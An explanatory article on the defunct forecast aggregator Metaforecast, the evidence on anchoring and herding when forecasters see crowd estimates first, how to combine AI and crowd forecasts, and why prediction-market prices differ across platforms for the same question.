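# Metaforecast and the practice of checking existing forecasts before forming a view on AI

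## What Metaforecast is and how it works

Metaforecast was a search engine for probabilities. Visitors typed in a word such as "China" or "semiconductors" and got a list of open questions about the future, each with the chance that a group of forecasters currently gave it. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, built the free site in early 2021 with help from Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made software for estimation and forecasting. The site supported the habit of looking up other people's estimates before deciding how likely something is. By mid-2026 it had stopped working and QURI was closing it down.

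Metaforecast was built to address the scattering of forecasts across many sites. Sempere and Gooen (2021), in *Introducing Metaforecast*, called forecasting a public good, since a published probability informs anyone who reads it. Forecasting sites had multiplied over the preceding years, with different users, incentives and formats. That variety was good for experimentation, but it meant that a reader with one question had a dozen places to look. Sites might word the same question differently, or publish their forecasts in different forms, such as probabilities, betting odds or whole distributions. Sempere and Gooen also thought that most sites catered to forecasters and did little for people who only want to read forecasts.

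### Reading and scoring a forecast

A forecasting platform is a website that collects probability estimates on specific questions, with or without money at stake. On Metaculus, the largest source in Metaforecast at its launch, volunteers enter probabilities and the site combines them. A prediction market is a platform where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 45 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 45%. Either way, the platform shows a single probability for the question, called the crowd forecast.

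How much to trust a forecast depends partly on liquidity, which is how much people can trade on a market without moving its price much. Where liquidity is low, one person with a few hundred dollars can shift the forecast. It also depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts, by what date and according to which source. Suppose two platforms ask whether a company will release a certain AI model by December. If one counts a preview for selected customers and the other counts only a public launch, their forecasts can differ widely even if their forecasters agree about the facts.

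The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy once outcomes are known. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% on every question always scores 0.25.

Calibration is a narrower property. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of a play-money market, tests it by checking whether events the market gives a P% chance happen P% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, while a forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones in advance would score close to zero.

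### From the platforms to the search page

Metaforecast collected forecasts from other platforms and produced none of its own. A program visited the platforms once a day, at 3:00 UTC according to the notes in QURI's *metaforecast*, the project's code repository, and refreshed the front page three hours later. Some platforms offered an API, which lets one program request data from another. For others, Sempere's code had to scrape the numbers from pages meant for human readers. For CSET-Foretell (a site for policy questions, then at Georgetown University), Good Judgment Open and Hypermind, whoever ran the program also had to open an account on each site and copy over the cookie that marks a user as logged in, as QURI explained to developers in early 2022. Each platform therefore had its own code, called a "fetcher", which someone had to fix whenever the platform changed.

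The fetchers converted what they found into records with a common format. One record from 13 August 2021 covers a Polymarket question on whether more than 2.5 million people would pass through US airport security on a single day by the end of that year. It contains the title, a link, the platform's name, a description and two options, "Yes" at about 45% and "No" at about 55%. It also has a time stamp and quality indicators: 12 forecasts, $5,807.70 of liquidity, $540.73 traded, and a four-star rating.

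Search came last and was crude at first. The early version looked for approximate matches between strings of letters. One reader who typed "Germany" got two relevant results followed by almost twenty irrelevant ones from Hypermind, because "Hypermind" contains an e, r, m, n and y. Later in 2021, Sempere switched to Algolia, a commercial search service that handles plurals and synonyms. He regretted giving up open-source software but found the results noticeably better. The project later moved to Elasticsearch, another search engine.

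Metaforecast only listed the probabilities and did not average them. If Metaculus and Polymarket both carried a question on the same event, a searcher saw two entries with two probabilities and had to open both to check whether the resolution criteria agreed. The sample record does not link a question to its counterpart on another platform. Replying to a reader of the launch post, the team contrasted forecasting questions with Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, where people know where to look for a particular kind of fact. Forecasting questions had ad hoc titles and no shared categories, so it was hard to know which topics people had already forecast.

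At launch the site tracked about 2,100 active questions, some 1,200 of them from Metaculus. Since more than half the questions came from a single community, the forecasts on a page of search results were not necessarily independent opinions. The site also listed 17,000 public models from Guesstimate, QURI's tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, though Sempere and Gooen acknowledged that these "aren't exactly forecasts".

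A more serious gap, for anyone interested in AI, was that Metaforecast could not display forecasts of dates or continuous quantities. Many questions about AI timelines are about the year in which a system will first do something, and the answer is a probability distribution over years. The site left out the crowd forecast for Metaculus questions of this kind, and would have shown a number only for a yes-or-no version, such as whether the system will do it by 2030.

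Metaforecast seems never to have started displaying forecasts of dates or quantities. In February 2022 its fetchers still collected only a few common properties, including whether a question was binary and, if so, its percentage. *Metaforecast late 2022 update* (2022) announced several new features, but no display of dates or quantities, and its sample data request returns named options with a probability for each. The forecasts left out could also be unsound. In early 2021 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the best result on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, would end up below the record a model had already set. Sempere blamed Metaculus's entry form, which made it awkward or impossible to draw a distribution with a sharp cutoff on one side.

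### The star rating

Metaforecast puts platforms side by side, so it needed a way to compare the reliability of their forecasts. A Metaculus question with 2,000 predictions is presumably more reliable than one with three. It is harder to compare the one with three to a Smarkets question on which people have bet £1,000, or to an estimate from Good Judgment's paid "superforecasters", whose number the company did not publish. As a stopgap, Sempere used a rating of one to five stars. The table gives his own version from *Introducing Metaforecast*.

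| Source | Kind | Stars at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Paid superforecasters | 4 |
| Metaculus | Volunteers | 2 below 100 forecasts, 3 from 101 to 300, 4 above 300 |
| Hypermind | Volunteers, with prizes | 3 |
| Good Judgment Open | Volunteers | 2 below 100 forecasts, 3 above |
| Polymarket | Real-money market | 3 above $1,000 of liquidity, otherwise 2 |
| PredictIt, Smarkets | Real-money markets | 2 |
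| CSET-Foretell | Policy questions | 1 below 100 forecasts, 2 above |
| Elicit, Omen, Guesstimate | Smaller or looser sources | 1 |

No source earned five stars. The thresholds came from people's impressions of the platforms, not from scores on past questions. Sempere had asked volunteers who knew the sites to propose a rule for turning a question's features into stars. A rule might, for example, give a question three stars, but only two if its probability was above 90% or below 10%. QURI kept a warning on the site's About page that the ratings had "a strong subjective component".

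Sempere then combined several people's rules, which mostly raised Polymarket's ratings. The airport question, with $5,807.70 of liquidity, had four stars, though Sempere's published rule would have given it three. The code for another platform, Manifold, takes marks from three raters, labelled "nuno", "eli" and "misha", then averages them and rounds to a whole number. The names match Sempere's forecasting team, whose other members were Eli Lifland and Misha Yagudin. If Polymarket's rating worked the same way and Sempere still gave three stars, fours from the other two would have been enough to raise the rating to four, since 11 divided by 3 rounds to 4.

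That market may not have deserved its four stars. It had 12 forecasts, and a Metaculus question with the same number got two stars. The argument for the higher rating is that anyone who thought 45% was badly wrong could have made money by correcting it. But people had traded only about $541 on the question, so few had tested the price by trading.

Readers asked at the time what the stars were supposed to measure, and Sempere and Gooen gave slightly different answers. Sempere accepted one reader's summary that the stars would ideally be based on how each platform's past forecasts had turned out, and that experienced users' guesses stood in until the data existed. He added that a platform should rate higher if its questions were easy and it nearly always got them right. Gooen wanted the expected score adjusted for difficulty, so that if the same question appeared on two platforms, a reader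 should trust the platform with more stars. A site full of near-certainties would therefore gain stars for them only under Sempere's version. That version suits someone deciding whether to rely on a single forecast, but someone with two conflicting forecasts needs Gooen's, which is much harder to build because platforms rarely ask the same questions.

Data on the platforms' accuracy did begin to appear. In *Project Themis*, wasabipesto is rebuilding an earlier scoring site, Calibration City, so that users can compare several platforms by their calibration and Brier scores. Metaforecast made little use of such evidence in its star ratings. When QURI archived the code repository in 2025, the to-do list still included revising Manifold's stars based on its forecasts for the US midterm elections.

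The About page also cautioned that prediction markets "rarely go above 95% or below 5%", which matters for anyone looking up an unlikely catastrophe. Before Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021, for example, Polymarket traders priced it at 85% to 93%. Correcting the last few points is hardly worth the fees and the trouble of moving money, so a market price of 4% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

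### Growth, upkeep and closure

Sempere first announced the search engine in a newsletter in early 2021, as a rough test version that he tentatively planned to update for a month. By the formal launch that March, QURI expected to support it for at least a year. Later in 2021 he added Kalshi and Betfair, where people bet real money, and two smaller sources, Rootclaim and CoupCast. These additions brought the total to a little over 3,500 questions. He also made the database downloadable and began saving a copy each day.

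Metaforecast added Manifold some months later, probably between December 2021 and late March 2022. Manifold is a play-money market where anyone can post a question and then decide how it resolves. It had only just appeared in December, and Sempere's first fetcher for it saved results to MongoDB, a database that QURI was removing from the code in late March. Metaforecast gave Manifold's markets one star, or two if trading was brisk, so visitors who limited their search to three stars or more would not have seen them.

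Metaforecast's funding was modest throughout. *ACX Grants Results* records that the blog Astral Codex Ten gave Sempere $10,000 for the site and for a Twitter bot that searched it. He had applied partly because server costs might rise if the bot became popular, and he later thought he should have asked for more. QURI relied on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

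Metaforecast's largest overhaul came in 2022, when Vyacheslav Matyuhin, a software engineer, rewrote much of the code and added a GraphQL interface that let other programs request exactly the fields they wanted. Visitors could now open a chart of a question's history, which the launch version had lacked, and combine questions into dashboards to embed on other sites. Global Guessing, a forecasting website, used these dashboards. Members of a Discord chat group could search Metaforecast through a bot called Fletcher. For a time, Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, also offered a search by meaning that Sempere considered far better than his own. By November 2022 development had slowed because it depended mostly on Sempere's spare time.

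After that, the fetchers fell out of date or stopped working. QURI listed those for Good Judgment and Kalshi as broken and those for Metaculus and Manifold as due for an update. Kalshi had restricted its new interface to account holders in the United States. QURI's list also included the task of finding a long-term maintainer. QURI then moved the code into the repository for Squiggle, its programming language for estimates, where its staff could maintain everything together, and archived the original repository in March 2025.

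Three months later, Sempere reported in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* that the site was still online and occasionally maintained, but that it had been costly to keep up and the dashboards "didn't take off". He suggested that people who wanted the data might do better with Adjacent's interface, a newer aggregator whose maintainer had more energy, though he said this could change.

A year later, on 19 June, Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time employees. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub would stay up, but QURI would formally end Metaforecast, which had not been functioning "for some time". Gooen did not say when it failed. It must have been after Sempere's report, unless the site was already serving stale numbers in 2025. He invited anyone who wanted to revive it to get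 in touch. Unless someone has revived it, any probability that still appears under Metaforecast's name in late 2026 is old, and descriptions of a live index of 2,100 questions repeat figures from March 2021.

### What has taken its place

Several tools now do parts of what Metaforecast did. By June 2024, a public online notebook called *all markets* combined data from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. Programmers and their AI agents can use pmxt to query and trade on several markets through a single interface. ForecastEdge's *Metaculus · Manifold · Polymarket* comes closest to Metaforecast's old search page. Unlike Metaforecast, it also compares the three platforms' probabilities for the same event and uses the AI model Claude to read the resolution criteria and suggest a probability.

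ForecastEdge's customers are traders, however. The product page advertises price alerts and a tracker of the most profitable Polymarket accounts, and it describes a disagreement between platforms as "Divergence = opportunity". For a reader who only wants to know how likely something is, the disagreement is a reason to open both questions and check their detailed terms. ForecastEdge draws on three sources and the *all markets* notebook on four, compared with Metaforecast's fourteen at launch. Neither ForecastEdge nor the notebook includes Good Judgment's superforecasters, the only forecasters to whom Sempere gave four stars without conditions.

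## Experiments on seeing other people's forecasts first

### The habit and its two orders

The habit behind Metaforecast is to look for a crowd forecast on a question about the future, and take it into account, before forming a view. It is an informal habit that no founding text seems to set out, and at least one forecasting guide omits it. In *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast*, written for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Tolchard (2022) tells newcomers to start with the base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In Tolchard's example, someone who feels 80% sure that a party will win an election learns that it has won 55% of all past elections and 30% of those in the last decade. They lower their estimate to about 50%, and only then consider the polls and the candidates. Tolchard suggests reading other users' comments for contrary evidence, but none of the guide's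 six steps is to look up the crowd's forecast.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists two ways to get a first-rate forecast before AI systems could supply one: pay superforecasters thousands of dollars and wait weeks, or check Metaculus and the prediction markets, which cover few questions. Linch (2020), in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, worried that people defer too much. Acquaintances in effective altruism would ask for a number, hear "I dunno, 10%?" and treat it as a fully informed prediction. Linch thought a reasonable person who had spent ten times as long on the question should trust their own judgment much more.

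People can read the crowd forecast before settling on a number, or they can write down an independent estimate first and revise it after looking. Looking first is quicker, but it makes anchoring more likely, which is adjusting too little from a number one has already seen. When many forecasters on the same platform do this, they herd, moving towards the visible forecasts and giving their own information less weight.

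### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

The best evidence on the two orders comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users studied were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people in other industries. Before entering a forecast, a user could open a page showing the company's past results, other users' forecasts and the average of those forecasts, called the consensus. Estimize logged page views, so Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, could tell which users had opened the page before forecasting.

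Da and Huang examined 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings releases from March 2012 to March 2015. Forecasts made after seeing other people's forecasts missed by about 0.7 cents less than other forecasts of the same release. But Da and Huang estimated that the consensus would be 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone looked at others' forecasts first than if nobody did, which is a lot when the median miss was three cents. They also averaged the two kinds of forecast separately for each release, and the average of those made without looking was closer to the truth 59% of the time.

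These users chose whether to look, and perhaps those with the least information of their own looked most. In 2015, Estimize therefore let Da and Huang hide the other forecasts from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. These "blind" users still saw past results and the Wall Street analysts' consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything. The users who could see everything were again slightly more accurate individually, by about a fifth of a cent, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in 62 of 103 releases. Da and Huang put the probability that this was chance below 1 in 10,000. That seems too low, since a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time.

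In a pilot covering 13 of these releases, Da and Huang also compared people's blind forecasts with the revisions the same people made after seeing the full page. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for 10 stocks, less accurate for two and tied for one, even though revising had made the individual forecasts more accurate for 10 of the 13. The 10–2 count overstates the blind consensus's advantage, because most of the differences in its favour were under half a cent (for Apple, a hundredth of a cent), while the largest difference, nearly three cents on the drug maker Gilead, favoured the revised consensus. Across all 13 stocks, the two had almost the same total error.

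After the experiments, and because of them, Estimize began in November 2015 to require users to enter a forecast before they could see anyone else's. Over the next year its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiments. Other things may have changed over the same period, and for stocks with more than 30 forecasts the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

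Da and Huang also found that herding carried popular users' early errors into the final consensus. The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but later forecasts drifted towards theirs.

### How better forecasters can make a worse crowd

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, and errors that they copy from each other do not. Suppose that n forecasters are unbiased, that each one's error has variance v (the average squared miss), and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

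v(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 20 forecasters make independent errors (r = 0), each with a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.05. If seeing each other's forecasts lowers each person's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3, the average has a variance of 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7/20), or about 0.23. Each forecaster is then more accurate, but the variance of the average is more than four times as large. Adding people would barely help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.21 however large the group is. Five of the original independent forecasters would do better, with a variance of 0.20.

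Da and Huang used a related identity to explain their results. The squared error of a consensus equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the consensus. In the example, the squared error of the consensus is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 before people see each other's forecasts and 0.7 − 0.47 = 0.23 afterwards. On Estimize, seeing other forecasts reduced both individual error and diversity, but diversity fell by more, so the consensus became less accurate.

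In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied the same problem in a laboratory. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone and answered every question five times, earning money for each answer within 40% of the truth and more for closer ones. Between rounds, students saw none of the others' answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and all 12 estimates on the remaining two.

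When students saw the others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's accuracy did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the estimates above and below the truth and taking the smaller number, which is at most six in a group of 12. Seeing others' answers lowered that number by about one. The students nevertheless grew more confident. Someone whose advisers agree closely therefore has reason to check whether they have seen each other's answers.

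The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong, since the groups' error fell slightly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is that most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the average on the screen was too high and pulled the low guesses up towards the truth. On the murder question, the true figure was 198 and the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 174.

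Later work suggests that the effect depends on the group. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling paper, argues that whether social influence is good or bad depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how the first estimates are distributed and how far influence is concentrated in a few people.

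### Combining one's own estimate with the crowd's

Suppose someone writes down 30% for an event and then finds a crowd forecast of 10%. The simple average is 20%. The two could also be combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which are 3 to 7 (0.43) and 1 to 9 (0.11). The square root of their product is 0.22, or a probability of about 18%.

The two methods differ little here, but they can give very different results for rare events. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the simple average is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. The simple average suits someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but cannot tell which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both are noisy estimates based on the same evidence.

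Equal weights are appropriate if the two estimates are about equally accurate. For independent errors, Da and Huang give a standard formula in which the weight on one's own estimate is its precision (one divided by its error variance) divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the crowd is four times as precise, one's own estimate gets a weight of one fifth, so 30% and a crowd forecast of 10% combine to 14%. Someone who has thought about the question for two minutes should probably stay closer to 10%. Someone who knows a relevant fact that the crowd has missed, or who has studied the question for weeks when only a dozen people have forecast it, can reasonably give their own estimate more weight. If the gap comes from different resolution criteria, no weighting will help, because the two forecasts are about different questions.

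People do not seem to choose these weights well by instinct. In 104 cases from the Estimize pilot, users who had forecast blind moved about halfway to the consensus once they saw it, which is close to a simple average. In the main sample, users gave their own information more weight than the formula recommends. This made their own forecasts less accurate but kept more independent information in the consensus, which Da and Huang suggest may be one reason Estimize beat Wall Street.

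Da and Huang's experiments are good evidence that a platform should collect forecasts blind. Someone who only wants an accurate answer should certainly look at other people's forecasts at some point, since looking made individuals more accurate. But the experiments leave open whether people who estimated first and then revised ended up more accurate than people who looked from the start. The main argument for estimating first is that a person then has their own number to combine with the crowd's, and can investigate any disagreement between the two.

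### Asking a language model

A language model can now supply that independent estimate, even if it forecasts less accurately than the crowd. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Most came from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, and for the rest they used statistical forecasts as the existing forecasts. Four openly available models then gave probabilities without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after calibration. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved the score to 0.0732, 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone.

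A less accurate forecaster can improve a better one if it makes different mistakes. For a single model, Tiwari and colleagues write the combination as g + λ(f − g), where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's and λ is the weight on the model. If y is the outcome (1 or 0) and E means the average over questions, the best weight is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

This is positive when the model's forecasts tend to be lower than existing forecasts that are too high and higher than those that are too low, whether or not the model is more accurate overall.

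The models' forecasts helped most on questions where few people had forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a model gave the 30% in the earlier example and the crowd gave 10%, the combined forecast would be 14% with the first weight and 10.6% with the second. Scores improved clearly on Manifold and hardly at all on Polymarket. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast before asking for theirs, the gain available from combining the two fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier score. Forecasters on Estimize also had less to add to the crowd's number when they had already seen it.

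The exact weights are uncertain. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size but the confidence interval included zero. Some answers may also have leaked to the models, because the questions were about the past, although the models' training data should have ended at least a month before each forecast date. The models were weak by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one with web search would probably deserve more weight.

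The strongest AI forecasters now do about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to forecast automatically. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 1.25 points that spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own test in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting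 company.)

These results do not show that every AI forecaster is good enough. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

Asking a good model is therefore a reasonable substitute for searching when no platform covers a question. If a crowd forecast exists, it is still worth looking up, but the model's answer is most useful if the model has not seen it. A model with web access may find the Polymarket price and return something close to it, and the user may then mistake the two for independent forecasts. The user is safer telling the model to ignore markets and other forecasts, then writing down its answer before looking up the crowd forecast.

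People also often make the wrong choice when a model disagrees with them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer is accepted if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

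The advantage came largely from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, people switched only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The tiebreaker was worse at rejecting wrong answers from the AI, but the AI was right in 77% of cases. Some of the gain may come from having a second person, which the method required in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People were also choosing between two answers, whereas forecasters can compromise between two probabilities. Still, given the 34% switching rate, a drawback of estimating first is that people may cling to their first number. Deciding how to weight the two forecasts before looking at the other one would guard against that.

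### How far the results apply to questions about AI

Earnings are an unusually good subject for blind forecasting. Companies report every quarter, so users soon learn how accurate their forecasts are. Relevant knowledge is also scattered, since an employee, a customer and an analyst may each know something the others don't. By contrast, people who forecast AI progress tend to read the same papers, company announcements and blogs, so their errors may be strongly correlated even if none has seen another's forecast. Hiding the crowd's forecast would remove only the correlation that comes from copying.

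Estimize users also gained from seeing the consensus because it was fairly accurate. Crowd forecasts about AI may not be as reliable. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly", in which leading human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress. A model and a crowd that share this error can agree closely and both be wrong, and averaging their forecasts will not correct it.

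Tiwari and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions, and the Metaculus comparison ran over a single summer, whereas many important questions about AI ask for a date years away. Others are conditional, such as how likely an accident would be if a certain law passed. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

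A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of how well someone handles very small probabilities. Linch pointed out that forecasts of 0% and 1% earn almost the same Brier score. The scores differ by only 0.0001 if the event does not happen, but for an AI catastrophe, whether the probability is 0% or 1% would matter a great deal.

Finally, Tiwari and colleagues based their weights on earlier questions, and left the existing forecast unchanged until at least 150 of those had resolved. Nobody has a comparable record for AI questions that take a decade to settle, so anyone combining estimates on them has to choose the weights by judgment.

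## Comparing platforms on the same question

Two sites often show different probabilities for the same question. Many of these differences have little to do with how likely the event is, so it's worth finding the cause before averaging the numbers or choosing between them.

Few questions appear on more than one platform. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 events that ten real-money markets, including Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt, had listed between 2018 and August 2025. They used language models to find events on different platforms with equivalent or logically related resolution criteria. Only about 6% of events had such a counterpart, and some of those were only loosely related, such as a Republican winning the 2028 election and J.D. Vance winning it. The overlap was mostly in prominent, long-running questions.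 Among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2 to 4 cents apart on a contract paying $1, even after allowing for trading costs.

Those figures are weak evidence about the sites where many AI forecasts appear. Gebele and Matthes left out Metaculus and Manifold because nobody risks real money there, and Good Judgment Open isn't among the ten either. The usual gap between Metaculus and Polymarket could be larger or smaller than 2 to 4 points.

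### Different resolution criteria

Kalshi and Polymarket have both run markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi's market uses the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. The titles look interchangeable, and both Gebele and Matthes's software and the person checking its work misclassified the pair.

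The platforms' rules for the 2024 US presidential election differed more subtly. Polymarket settled its market when the major news networks called the race, while Kalshi settled on who was inaugurated. If Donald Trump had won in November and died in December, a bet on him would have paid out on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi. His price should therefore have been slightly higher on Polymarket. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that it averaged 59.5% there over the last month of the campaign, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. But for the rules alone to explain the gap, traders would have had to believe there was a 2.4% chance that Trump would win and then fail to take office eleven weeks later. That seems too high, so something else probably contributed.

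Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Two Models of Event Finality* that two contracts that settled the same way in the past may still have different rules for things that didn't happen, such as a postponement or a correction to official data.

### Different deadlines

Suppose one site gives an event a 20% chance of happening within one year and another gives it 45% within three. If the risk is the same each year, and p is the chance in one year, the chance within T years is

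1 − (1 − p)^T

A 20% annual probability gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, over three years. A 45% probability over three years implies about 18% a year. The two sites' forecasts are therefore close, although one listed number is more than twice the other.

The constant-risk assumption often fails. If an event depends on a scheduled decision, such as a vote in the second year, nearly all the risk may fall on that date. The yearly risk may also rise, as with an AI milestone that needs several more years of work, or decline, as with a war that is most likely during a present crisis.

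Uncertainty about the rate matters too. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 40% or zero. The one-year probability is still 20%, but the three-year probability is half of 1 − 0.6³, or about 39%. A year without the event would be evidence that it can't happen, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

A reader can also compare the sites without assuming anything about the rate. If the event has a 20% chance of happening within one year and a 45% chance within three, the chance that it happens in the second or third year, given that it didn't happen in the first, is (0.45 − 0.20)/0.80, or 31%. The reader can then ask whether 31% is plausible. If the site with the later deadline shows the lower probability and the rules are otherwise the same, the forecasts conflict.

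### Different ways of producing the number

Platforms can turn the same opinions into different numbers. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 70%. The median is 12% and the mean is about 23%. A market price could be higher still if the person who believes 70% is rich and confident, or close to 10% if that person doesn't trade.

Prices depend heavily on a few active people. Crane and Strumpf found that traders with more than 100 trades each accounted for 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which reduces each person's influence but also makes it harder for well-informed traders to correct a bad price. On play-money sites, influence comes from past success or time spent on the site. Hypermind, for example, gives everyone the same starting sum and no refills, so poor forecasters lose their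 influence.

Bookmakers' odds include a margin that has to be removed before comparing them with these numbers. Decimal odds of 1.90 on both sides of an even contest imply 52.6% each, or 105% in total, and the extra 5% is the margin. Dividing each figure by the total brings both back to 50%. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) report an average spread of 6.2 points across nine betting platforms during the 2024 election, but they didn't remove the margin, so part of the spread comes from it rather than from disagreement.

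Exchange prices can have a similar problem. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the Trump and Harris prices did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. If one contract costs 60 cents and its opposite costs 43, a better estimate of the first outcome's probability is 60/103, or about 58%.

### Trading costs and thin markets

Price gaps between two equivalent markets can persist even when traders could profit by closing them. If "Yes" costs 45 cents on one site and "No" costs 52 cents on another, buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. But the profit is only about 3%, fees may use it up, and the money is tied up until both markets settle. If that takes a year, a savings account might pay more. Some traders also can't legally use both sites. US residents, for example, are barred from the betting exchange Betfair.

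If two platforms' rules differ even slightly, a gap between their prices doesn't guarantee a profit. When Trump's price was higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, the obvious trade was to bet on him on Kalshi and against him on Polymarket. Both bets would have lost if he had won the election but never taken office.

Gebele and Matthes argue that such obstacles, rather than different beliefs, explain the gaps that remain in busy markets. The two explanations are hard to separate. Kalshi mainly serves Americans and Polymarket had a largely different set of traders, so the two groups may have disagreed about Trump's chances, while the obstacles kept anyone from trading the disagreement away. Crane and Strumpf note that in the same month a single trader built a position on Trump on Polymarket, reported at more than $30 million, but they don't estimate how much of the gap came from that trader.

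Low trading volume is a reason for caution, though the evidence is mixed. On Manifold, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that barely traded markets did only slightly better than the base rate. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 mana (the site's play currency) of trading, and markets above 10,000 did no better. A market due to resolve in a year also carried almost no information in its first few days. On Kalshi, 24 contracts on individual House races drew only $236,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's statistical model beat their prices, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.241, but the contracts were open for just six days. Good Authority, summarising a study of more than 2,500 political markets, reports that busier markets were no more accurate once the researchers accounted for the type of event.

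If two markets have the same rules and deadlines, both are active, and the gap between their prices is much larger than trading costs, their traders probably disagree. Agreement between platforms is weaker evidence than it looks, because traders watch other sites. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports a comparison by Ng and colleagues of four platforms during the 2024 election. The platforms' probabilities differed for long periods, yet Polymarket's price helped predict Kalshi's later price and not the other way round, so the same probability on both sites amounted to less than two independent opinions.

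### Which platform is more accurate

A platform's average Brier score depends on which questions it asks as well as how accurate its forecasts are, so comparing platforms by their averages can mislead. A site that covers only fair coin tosses and always forecasts 50% gives the correct probability every time and scores 0.25. A site that covers only events that happen 5% of the time and always forecasts 10% gives twice the correct probability, yet gets a better (lower) score of 0.05.

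*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) used data on 347,373 Kalshi markets. Halfway through their lives, 305,064 of them were priced between 45% and 50%. Most of these were short-term contracts close to a coin toss. The 305,064 markets alone would give Kalshi an average score of about 0.22 at that point, even if every other price on the site were perfect.

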